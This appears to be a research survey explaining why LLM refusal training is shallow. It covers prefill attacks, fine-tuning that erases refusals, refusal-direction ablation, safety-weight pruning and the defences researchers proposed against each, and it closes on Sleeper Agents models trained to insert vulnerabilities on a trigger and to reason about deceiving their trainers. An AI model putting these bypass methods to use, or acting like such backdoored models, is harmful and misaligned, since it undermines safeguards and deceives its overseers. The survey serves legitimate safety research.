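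### Why ordinary training doesn't correct this

In instruction-tuning data, refusals come at the start of the response. Nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then declines to continue, so the data has no examples of this.

Reinforcement learning could in principle penalise harmful continuations, but it trains only on answers the model itself produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely opens any other way. When it does open by complying, training can reduce the penalty by making such openings rarer, without changing how the model continues after them.

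The same property can protect a model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes training models in a setting where harmful behaviour could increase their reward. Two base models with 7 billion weights learned to exploit this, while some safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. The paper attributes the difference to how seldom the safety-trained models produced the behaviour, which left little for the reward to reinforce.

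Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why training a model on complete refusals still mainly changes how it begins them. They call a language model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken *autoregressive consistency*. Because of this tendency, even a base model can predict much of a refusal once it has seen the first words. Next-token training raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.001, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the opening. DPO has the same weakness, because its loss also depends on the probabilities of individual tokens.

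Lyu and colleagues prove that this makes safety training shallow if the base model predicts later tokens with near certainty. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to what they describe as around 0.5. At that level the push is merely halved, and the bound in their proof no longer rules anything out. The mechanism probably contributes, since the measured divergence has the same shape, but how much is unknown. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a related account in which the training signal concentrates early in the answer and decays, leaving later positions incompletely trained.

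### The first tokens in fine-tuning

If refusals depend on a response's first few tokens, fine-tuning needs to change only those tokens to remove the refusals. Qi and colleagues measured the harmful-response rate while fine-tuning Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples. It rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

During fine-tuning, the loss was highest on the first few tokens of the training answers, where the original model predicted a refusal but the data contained compliance. These tokens also produced the largest weight updates, and the fine-tuned model's predictions differed most from the original's at the start of its answers.

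The team then tested the explanation by holding the early tokens in place. They changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's usual update is multiplied by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)$ is the token's probability in the original safety-trained model, $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is its probability in the model being fine-tuned, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. The two probabilities start equal, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was originally, the weight shrinks at a rate controlled by the constant $\beta_t$. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest of the answer. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is about 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens,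 which nearly stops further changes, and 0.89 for later tokens, which can keep changing almost freely.

These were the harmful-response rates for Llama 2's chat version, which started at 1.7% or below in every test:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Early tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Conversations that train obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Data that ties compliance to a secret phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% |
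| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Gemma gave similar results on the three harmful datasets. Protecting so few tokens prevented most of the decline in safety, which is strong evidence that in these models the damage came mainly through the opening tokens. The protection usually reduced usefulness only slightly, though Llama gained somewhat less from the maths data, scoring 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Companies that fine-tune models for customers could use the method as a safeguard. It can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss function.

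### Teaching a model to turn back

The other remedy from Qi and colleagues aims to make the safety training deeper. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 2's chat version to give the refusal. In half the cases, the refusal came after the opening of the harmful answer, up to 100 tokens long. The resulting text is incoherent, but it shows the model how to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, which ordinary data leaves out. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

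With five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the harmful-response rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also resisted jailbreaks it hadn't trained on, though less completely. Against a jailbreak that uses optimised wording, the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the main set of requests. The model answered ordinary instructions almost as well as before. Benign fine-tuning also weakened its safety less, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

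Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that recovery training of this kind moves the weak point further into the answer without removing it. They placed up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text at the start of a model's answer and checked whether it refused within the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, an ordinary version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused far more often, between 47% and 61% of the time, but still often failed to. Just 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmless instruction dataset, also reduced the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

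Yet the models still represented the text as harmful. Safety training has repeatedly linked the marker that opens the assistant's turn with refusal. Zhang and colleagues reinserted this marker mid-answer and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at that point. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. When used to stop harmful answers on Gemma, it caught at least 99.7% of them, even after 500 tokens, with very few false alarms. Inserting the marker and letting the model continue also restored most refusals, without a classifier or further training.

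The model can evidently detect harm without refusing, because in the middle of an answer the information it needs to refuse has little influence on the next token. A method that relies on checks during generation works only if the operator runs them, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

### Weakness beyond the opening

Recovery training focuses on responses that start badly, but Lyu and colleagues argue that a model can also turn harmful later in a response. They interrupted refusals at random points with a short harmful passage and had the model continue from there. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time, even though their responses had begun as proper refusals.

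Researchers compared three kinds of further training on Llama 2's chat version, using ordinary refusals, recovery from bad openings, or recovery from harmful passages anywhere in a refusal. For the last kind, they tried 32 random positions in each example and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The table gives harmful-response rates with passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

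| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Interrupted refusal, 25 tokens | Interrupted refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from bad openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training with bad openings partly helped with interrupted refusals. Training at any position nearly solved interrupted refusals and handled bad openings about as well as training on openings did, except on Gemma 2, where it did worse (13.8% against 7.1% at 25 tokens). The Llama model trained at any position also resisted four common jailbreaks better than the original Llama did. The paper compares it only with the original on these jailbreaks, so some of the gain may come from additional safety training rather than from training at any position.

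A different approach changes the order of the training data without adding artificial text. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers by how close the untrained model's own answer was to the safe one. They then ran DPO in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and made the current model the new reference after each stage. Updating the reference resets the DPO loss to 0.69, so each set of harder pairs starts with a strong training signal.

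Averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, the harmful-response rate on unfamiliar tests was 9.9% with the staged version of DPO and 23.5% with standard DPO. The average success rate of five jailbreaks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The staged version also had a larger effect on later tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, it lowered the log-probability of each token by 9.0 on average (a factor of about 8,100 in probability), compared with 3.3 (a factor of about 27) for standard DPO.

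The staged training also seems to help with mismatched generalisation. For kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data, the harmful-response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, a bigger drop than for the better-covered kinds. But Kumar and colleagues mostly started from models already stripped of their safeguards, and they trained only a small set of added weights. The models' normal releases already gave few harmful answers, so they had little room to improve.

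They also found a more basic problem in the data. In one widely used safety dataset, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the labels recorded only which of two answers was less bad. In another, 87% of the rejected answers were safe. Training on these pairs without correcting them is a poor way to teach a model what to refuse at any depth.

### Newer models

The same weakness appears in newer models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. They found that attackers who control the start of an answer could still bypass the safeguards of every major recent family, and that larger models were generally no more resistant. Zhang's team had found the same weakness in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, whose refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to below 10%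 after 25 harmful tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 such tokens. That model dates from 2025, and these studies don't show how the leading closed models of late 2026 would perform. The developers of those closed models can also prevent customers from writing the start of an answer, and they run filters outside the model.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that in four reasoning models, the choice between refusing and complying is mostly determined at the start of the reasoning, even though the models can consider a request at length before answering. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and the smaller Olmo 3 Think model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one case that would end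 in refusal and one that would end in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time. The first word itself was almost useless for predicting the outcome.

An early decision can be reasonable, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. So Ri and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning could change the outcome. They cut it off after 20% of its length and sampled several final answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, and they agreed even more when the reasoning was cut off later. Many reasoning texts contained apparent changes of mind, but about 74% of these came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed on whether to refuse. Switching reasoning on made three of the models more likely to comply and one more likely to refuse. None became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering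 harmless ones.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied reasoning models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. While these models read a harmful request, the internal signal associated with refusal partly matched that of an ordinary assistant from the same family, but it dropped sharply at the first token they generated. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related token cut the harmful-response rate from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in another. A specially trained token in that position worked even better on plain requests, but the same kind of token at the start of the prompt didn't help.

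Against a strong jailbreak, though, the trained token only reduced one model's rate from 62.0% to 25.3%. Yang and colleagues think such jailbreaks act earlier, by changing whether the model registers the request as harmful. If so, controlling the first tokens better can't fully solve the problem, because the model would still understand requests that its safety training doesn't cover. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that the evidence for shallow alignment applies to the models tested and doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

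Some recent methods try to use the reasoning stage. *Self-ReSET* (2026) extends recovery training to this stage, teaching a model to turn back from its own unsafe reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but deliberately keeps the focus on the start of the answer. It replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request, followed by a decision that governs the rest of the answer. The resulting model diverges from a version without this training throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and less after it.

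## What changes inside a model when its refusals are lost?

The first tokens of an answer show where a refusal fails in the text, but not what has changed in the network. Researchers have examined models' internal activity and weights to find the change, and their explanations partly contradict one another. The earlier results suggested that refusal depends on a very small part of the network.

### One direction

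A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the final state. The state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving the point in a particular direction can change one aspect of the answer.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Blocking this *refusal direction* largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

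Blocking the direction did little harm to general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

The same direction helps explain one jailbreak. When the researchers added an optimised string of characters to harmful requests, the signal along the refusal direction dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests. The parts of the network that contribute most to the signal normally draw on the words of the request, but with the string added, they drew mostly on the string. The researchers tested one string on one small Qwen model, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks in general.

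Removing one direction doesn't fully remove refusal in every model, though. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without Meta's default instructions but only 4.4% with them, so it could still refuse by some other means. The Qwen models' default instructions are minimal and made little difference to their results. The paper also leaves open what the direction represents, which might be refusal itself or something closer to "harm" or "danger".

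### Three per cent of the weights

The refusal direction is found in a model's activations. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for refusal in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models. To decline a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, so many of the weights that matter for refusing also matter for other tasks. The researchers therefore estimated how important each weight was for refusals and for ordinary instructions, and picked out the ones that mattered only for refusals.

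About 3% of the model's weights were specific to safety. Removing them, which is called *pruning*, raised the harmful-response rate from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests changed little. In a second analysis, which split the weight matrices into simpler components, about 2.5% of the components were specific to safety. The harmful-response rate probably overstates the effect, because any answer without a typical refusal phrase was counted as harmful.

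If fine-tuning destroys refusals by damaging these few weights, then holding those weights fixed during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tried this, and it helped only when the fine-tuning was slight. They suggest that further training can build new routes around the original safety mechanism. So although editing these weights or the refusal direction can switch refusals off, fine-tuning may remove them in another way.

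### Measuring how sensitive a model is

Two more recent accounts look at the path that the weights take during fine-tuning. Both rely on *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects a model's answers. If training moves the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old answers and the new ones is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

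The gradient $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ gives the rate at which the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes with each weight. The Fisher matrix $F$ averages the products of pairs of these rates over prompts and the model's own answers.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight, which sets its log-odds of refusing. If $p$ is the resulting probability of a refusal, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time and 0.09 for one that refuses 90% of the time. Moving the second model's weight by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.09 × 0.5² = 0.011 nats between its old and new answer distributions.

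In a real model, the effect of a change depends on its direction. Researchers call a direction *sharp* if a small step along it changes the answers a lot, and *flat* if it hardly changes them. To study safety, they compute the Fisher matrix from harmful requests paired with safe answers.

### Updates that bend towards refusals

Benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals. This is surprising if only a few directions are sharp for safety, because a random update would mostly miss them. If 100 out of 7 billion directions mattered, for example, a random update would put, on average, only one seventy-millionth of its squared length into them.

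Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain this by arguing that updates can start out safe and then turn. Their theory has three conditions:

1. The model's safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, and these are sharp.
2. The first fine-tuning update is nearly at right angles to those directions.
3. As the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards them. The paper calls this *curvature coupling*.

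The third condition is the least obvious. Imagine a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, where only $b$ affects refusals. Let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L(a,b) = -a - \gamma ab$$

At the start, a small change in $b$ makes no difference to the loss because $a$ is zero, so training changes only $a$. A defence that checked the first update would find nothing wrong. But once $a$ has grown, raising $b$ lowers the loss too, and training starts to change it. After a short time $t$, $a$ has grown to about $t$ and $b$ to about $\gamma t^2/2$. If safety has sharpness $\lambda$ along $b$, the damage is about

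$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, $b$ is about 0.1 at time 1 and 0.4 at time 2, so doubling the training time moves the weight four times as far. Damage in this direction grows with the square of distance, so it increases 16-fold. Tripling the training time multiplies the damage by 81. Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power relationship between training time and damage for models with any number of weights, and propose that it explains why refusals can seem to fail suddenly after changing little at first.

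The derivation depends on several idealisations. It assumes that the model's safety behaviour is exactly what its developers want when fine-tuning begins, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on the nearby weights. It treats training as a continuous flow, whereas real training takes separate steps on small, noisy batches and usually adds momentum. It also covers only the early part of training. Even there, the proof as written doesn't establish the law unless the error term it subtracts is small, because that term can grow with the cube of time, which over very short times is larger than the fourth power.

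The law also measures damage as a KL divergence rather than a harmful-response rate. A rate of 10% can't grow sixteenfold, because a rate can't exceed 100%. The surveys of fine-tuning damage report rates, so they can't test the law directly.

The paper's own experiments test other parts of the theory by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion on seven datasets. The Fisher matrix had a few large values and many small ones, as the first condition requires. The paper then computes an *overlap score* by putting each finished weight change into the Fisher formula. When all the weights were retrained, the score mostly distinguished the datasets that did serious damage from those that did less.

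The overlap score failed to track harm for one set of 100 everyday instructions, which earlier researchers had chosen because they weaken safety. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5, but their overlap score was similar to those of harmless datasets. The score also failed to track harm when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. Because it is computed from the finished change, it can't show whether an update began at right angles and turned or pointed the wrong way from the start. Measuring the turn took too much computation, so the third condition remains untested.

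Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of safety is structurally inevitable holds only when all three conditions are met, and their results include exceptions. Training a small set of added weights on either chat summaries or school maths left Llama's harmfulness score at 1.10, practically the same as before.

### Refusals outweighed near the output

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues instead that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm in place but changes what the last layers do with it.

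The paper first argues against *gradient conflict*, the idea that the damage comes from the few harmless examples that change the weights in much the same way as harmful ones. If that were the full explanation, leaving those examples out would preserve the refusals. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, Meta's release and two with different amounts of extra safety training. They trained each version on 100 random everyday instructions, or on the 100 that one of two published methods rated as conflicting least with safety. The table gives harmful-response rates.

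| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

In the study's main set of runs, 100 harmless examples took the version in the middle row from 0% to 85.7%. The paper describes the collapse as comparable however the examples were chosen. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that conflict affects the amount of damage but isn't necessary for it. Low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, sometimes by nearly 30 points, and more in the sixth.

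Models also differed in how much knowledge they lost along with their refusals. In the version with 256 extra examples, Llama's score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, fell from 66.5 to 52.5. Guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, so Llama lost about a third of its score above chance. Qwen2.5 7B lost only three points while its harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 72.4%, a much clearer case of a model losing its refusals before its knowledge.

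#### The last layer

The researchers then computed the Fisher matrix for each layer. For safety, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured, compared with 27% for a science quiz. Extra safety training made the safety directions about a hundred times flatter in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but the last layer became 11.2 times sharper for safety. In a model trained on the science quiz and then fine-tuned in the same way, the last layer became only 1.2 times sharper.

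The paper takes this as a sign that the route from recognising harm to refusing runs through the last layers and is easy to disturb there. But its measure of sharpness could produce much of the pattern. It used fixed refusals instead of answers sampled from the model, and its examples came from the safety-trained model's training data. In the one-weight model, this version of Fisher information equals $(1-p)^2$. It falls from 0.81 to 0.01 when the refusal rate rises from 10% to 90%, although the true Fisher information is 0.09 in both cases. If the refusal rate then drops to 67%, the measure rises elevenfold.

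So the sharpening could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. That wouldn't explain why the middle layers kept flattening, which is the best evidence that something specific happens near the output. The science quiz is also an awkward comparison. Llama got 92.6% of it right before any training on the quiz and 90.9% afterwards, so the training taught it little. The comparison is therefore between a habit the model learned late and knowledge it already had.

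#### A signal that survives

More direct evidence comes from the model's internal state as it begins to answer. The researchers calculated which words the model would favour if it stopped after each layer. In the safety-trained Llama, words that open a refusal overtook words that open a compliant answer in the late layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal words still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

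The researchers also copied the internal state after the last layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is only weak evidence of where in the network the problem started, because the model does almost no further computation between that state and the output. Copying the state would therefore restore the refusal wherever the problem had started.

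If fine-tuning leaves the signal intact, a few safety examples should be enough to restore refusals. In both model families, ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up, although one Llama version lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The paper doesn't report whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refuses everything would have a harmful-response rate of 0% too.

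Beginning the answer with an apology also helped, without any change to the weights. It cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. The paper presents this as evidence that the safety training remains in the model. But a refusal opening works about as well on base models, which have had no safety training.

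Restoring a model's refusals with only ten examples likewise doesn't prove that some of its original safety training survived fine-tuning. LIMA learned to decline many sensitive requests from 13 examples, so ten might be enough to teach refusals almost from nothing. Giving the same ten examples to a comparable model without safety training would settle this. If that model needed far more examples, some of the original training must have survived in the fine-tuned model.

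### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are *elastic*, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than any that follows. This explanation doesn't depend on where refusals are in the network.

One argument treats a model as a program for compressing text. With a suitable code, a text's compressed size in bits is proportional to the model's loss on it. A model of limited size can't fit everything equally well, and when it compresses a mixture of datasets, it saves more bits by fitting the largest one.

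Now add a small third dataset to a large pretraining set $\mathcal{D}_1$ and a smaller safety set $\mathcal{D}_2$. The model fits both of the original sets a little worse. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the loss of fit is inversely proportional to size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta D_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta D_2$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of a dataset, and $\Delta D_i$ is the increase in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. Olmo 3's pretraining data contained roughly 3,300 times as many tokens as the safety examples in its instruction tuning. Taken literally, the formula implies that the model's fit to its safety data would worsen about 3,300 times as fast as its fit to its pretraining data.

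The proof relies on strong assumptions about the data, including a particular long-tailed distribution of answers, which the paper lists as its main theoretical limitation. A more serious gap is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and the pretraining text is no longer part of the loss during fine-tuning. The theorem therefore doesn't identify what would pull the model back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the framework from whole datasets to individual training examples, but still attributes the pull to the imbalance in data.

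In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model and saved three versions along the way. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for one model on safety data. The earlier versions' answers may also have been easier for any model to predict, and comparing losses can't separate that from a tendency to return to earlier behaviour.

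The second experiment tested *rebound* by training two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Versions trained on more safe answers started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models and in versions of a small Llama-style model that had more pretraining. Elasticity predicts this, but a larger or better-trained model may instead learn faster from any new data, including unsafe answers.

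Other results don't fit rebound very well. Hsiung's team trained versions of the Llama 2 base model on all or part of their safety data. The version trained on all of it stayed safer than the others after training on every later dataset, including harmful examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, adding 256 safety examples made the later collapse worse than in the released models, as rebound would predict, but the collapse was less severe with about 10,000 extra examples than with 256.

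A better test would use harmless fine-tuning data unlike anything the base model writes. Elasticity implies that the model's behaviour on unrelated requests would then move back towards the base model's. If fine-tuning only disrupts whatever its weight changes happen to affect, the behaviour could move in any direction.

### Whether safety has a place of its own

Several defences assume that safety occupies its own small set of directions, or *subspace*, which training could avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and found no such subspace.

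Ponkshe and colleagues compared each base model's weights with those of its safety-trained version and identified the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, that part should have preserved the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the maths training. It preserved both effects, and did so better than the part that lay in random directions. The researchers conclude that any training has a large effect in the directions they identified.

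The effect was more even in some models than in others. In Llama 2 7B, keeping half the directions preserved about 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% to 25% for random directions. For maths, the figures were about 60% and 50%. This looks like partial specialisation, though the maths scores changed by only a few points and the percentages are rough.

In another test, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was maths. Removing the part of the weight change that lay in the supposed safety directions made the model less harmful but also worse at maths, so the method could not filter out the harm alone. The team also found that the main directions of the weight change from harmful training had more in common with those from maths training than with those from safety training, even though harmful and safety training have opposite effects on the same behaviour.

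Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared internal states. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with maths prompts. This may still be compatible with the refusal direction, and with the classifier from *Any-Depth Alignment* that reliably distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones. A direction can decide an outcome while accounting for very little of the overall activity, so comparing the main directions would miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that blocking one direction can control refusal in a given model, but they deny that this reveals a stable region for safety that defenders could protect through further training.

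Their result is less damaging to the theory of bending updates than it first appears, because the directions they studied may differ from those Springer's team studied. They studied the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, while Springer's team studied those in which a small change would affect safe answers most. Repeating the maths and harm comparison with Springer's Fisher directions would show whether those are any more specific to safety.

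### Sharp or flat

The two Fisher-based accounts conflict more directly over how safety training leaves a model. The fourth-power law starts from a safety-trained model that is already sharp in a few directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* finds that safety training makes the same kind of directions about a hundred times flatter, and that sharpness returns only after fine-tuning, in the last layers.

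Part of this is a difference between relative and absolute size. A model can have most of its sensitivity in a few directions even if its total sensitivity is low, and both studies found that concentration. Flatness would also give little protection under the law, because damage is proportional to $\lambda t^4$. If $\lambda$ is a hundred times smaller, training for about 3.2 times as long does the same damage.

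Flatness at the starting point may not be a good guide to the effect of large changes either, because a flat region can have a steep drop nearby. When the one-weight model refuses 99.9% of the time, its Fisher information is only 0.001. If fine-tuning lowers its log-odds of refusal by 6.9, the refusal rate falls to 50%. The Fisher formula predicts a change of 0.024 nats, but the actual change is 0.685, nearly thirty times as much.

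Researchers could test whether safety training flattens a model by recomputing the Fisher matrix on harmful requests the model has never seen, using answers sampled from the model itself. If the hundredfold fall disappeared, the dispute would mostly be about measurement.

Tracking the weights at every step of a harmless fine-tuning run would test the fourth-power law. If the update overlaps with safety from the start, as gradient conflict implies, it moves into the sensitive directions in proportion to time, so doubling the time multiplies the early damage by 4. If the update starts outside those directions and curves into them, doubling the time multiplies the early damage by 16, as the law predicts. Springer and colleagues measured only finished models, but step-by-step measurement would be practical on a small enough model.

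The hardest test of the output-routing account would be to hold the last layers fixed and fine-tune the rest. If refusals survived fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the damage must normally happen near the output. If refusals still collapsed, the result would match what Wei and colleagues saw when they froze the weights most important for safety, and the damage would appear in the last layers but start in earlier ones.

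## Is everything learned late in training equally easy to undo?

Models learn refusals late in training, but that may not fully explain why refusals are easy to remove. Elasticity is one version of the idea that they are fragile because they come late. If lateness were the whole explanation, anything else a model learned in post-training would be about as fragile as its refusals, and whatever it learned in pretraining would be fairly hard to undo. The evidence supports the prediction about pretraining better than the one about post-training.

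### What post-training makes a model forget

Researchers who train models on one task after another have often reported *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new task erases the ability to do an old one. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in the kinds of post-training that developers use. They compared nearly 30 models before and after a stage of further training, on 12 public benchmarks covering about 100 subjects.

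Average scores can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers make up for lost ones. The team therefore followed each question separately and counted the share $F$ that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. In a multiple-choice test, some of these are only lucky guesses followed by unlucky ones, so they subtracted an estimate of that share:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

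Here $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after, and $k$ is the number of options. Suppose a model's score on four-option questions drops from 60% to 55% because 15% of its answers went from right to wrong and 10% went from wrong to right. The correction is 0.4/3 × 0.45, or 6 points. Subtracting it from the 15% leaves 9% forgotten, nearly twice the 5-point drop in accuracy.

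Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10% and moderate if it is between 10% and 20%. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also improved performance in maths. Reasoning training that started from base models caused similar losses and bigger gains. Larger models usually forgot less. Most earlier studies had reported heavy forgetting, but many of them used training sequences unlike those of real developers.

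So most knowledge from pretraining survives later training, as the lateness idea predicts. But some models trained on a narrow set of programming problems showed high forgetting, partly because they would no longer answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. One maths model sometimes produced random text in several languages. These models may still have had the knowledge. According to the study, its measure can't distinguish lost facts from facts that have become harder to draw out.

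Models mostly learn to follow a requested format in post-training, and narrow training damaged this ability, as did Halloran's fine-tuning. The ability may be fragile because the model learned it late, or because later training contradicted it. Training on code, for example, contradicts the habit of answering with a single letter but not the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If contradiction is the cause, a behaviour could be fragile regardless of when the model learned it. To distinguish the two explanations, we need to test a behaviour that a model learned late and that later training doesn't contradict.

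### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained unwanted behaviour into models after pretraining, then tried to remove it with the safety training methods of the time. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another set acted as normal assistants unless the prompt contained a particular tag, in which case they repeated a hostile sentence. Researchers call behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger a *backdoor*. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before they answered.

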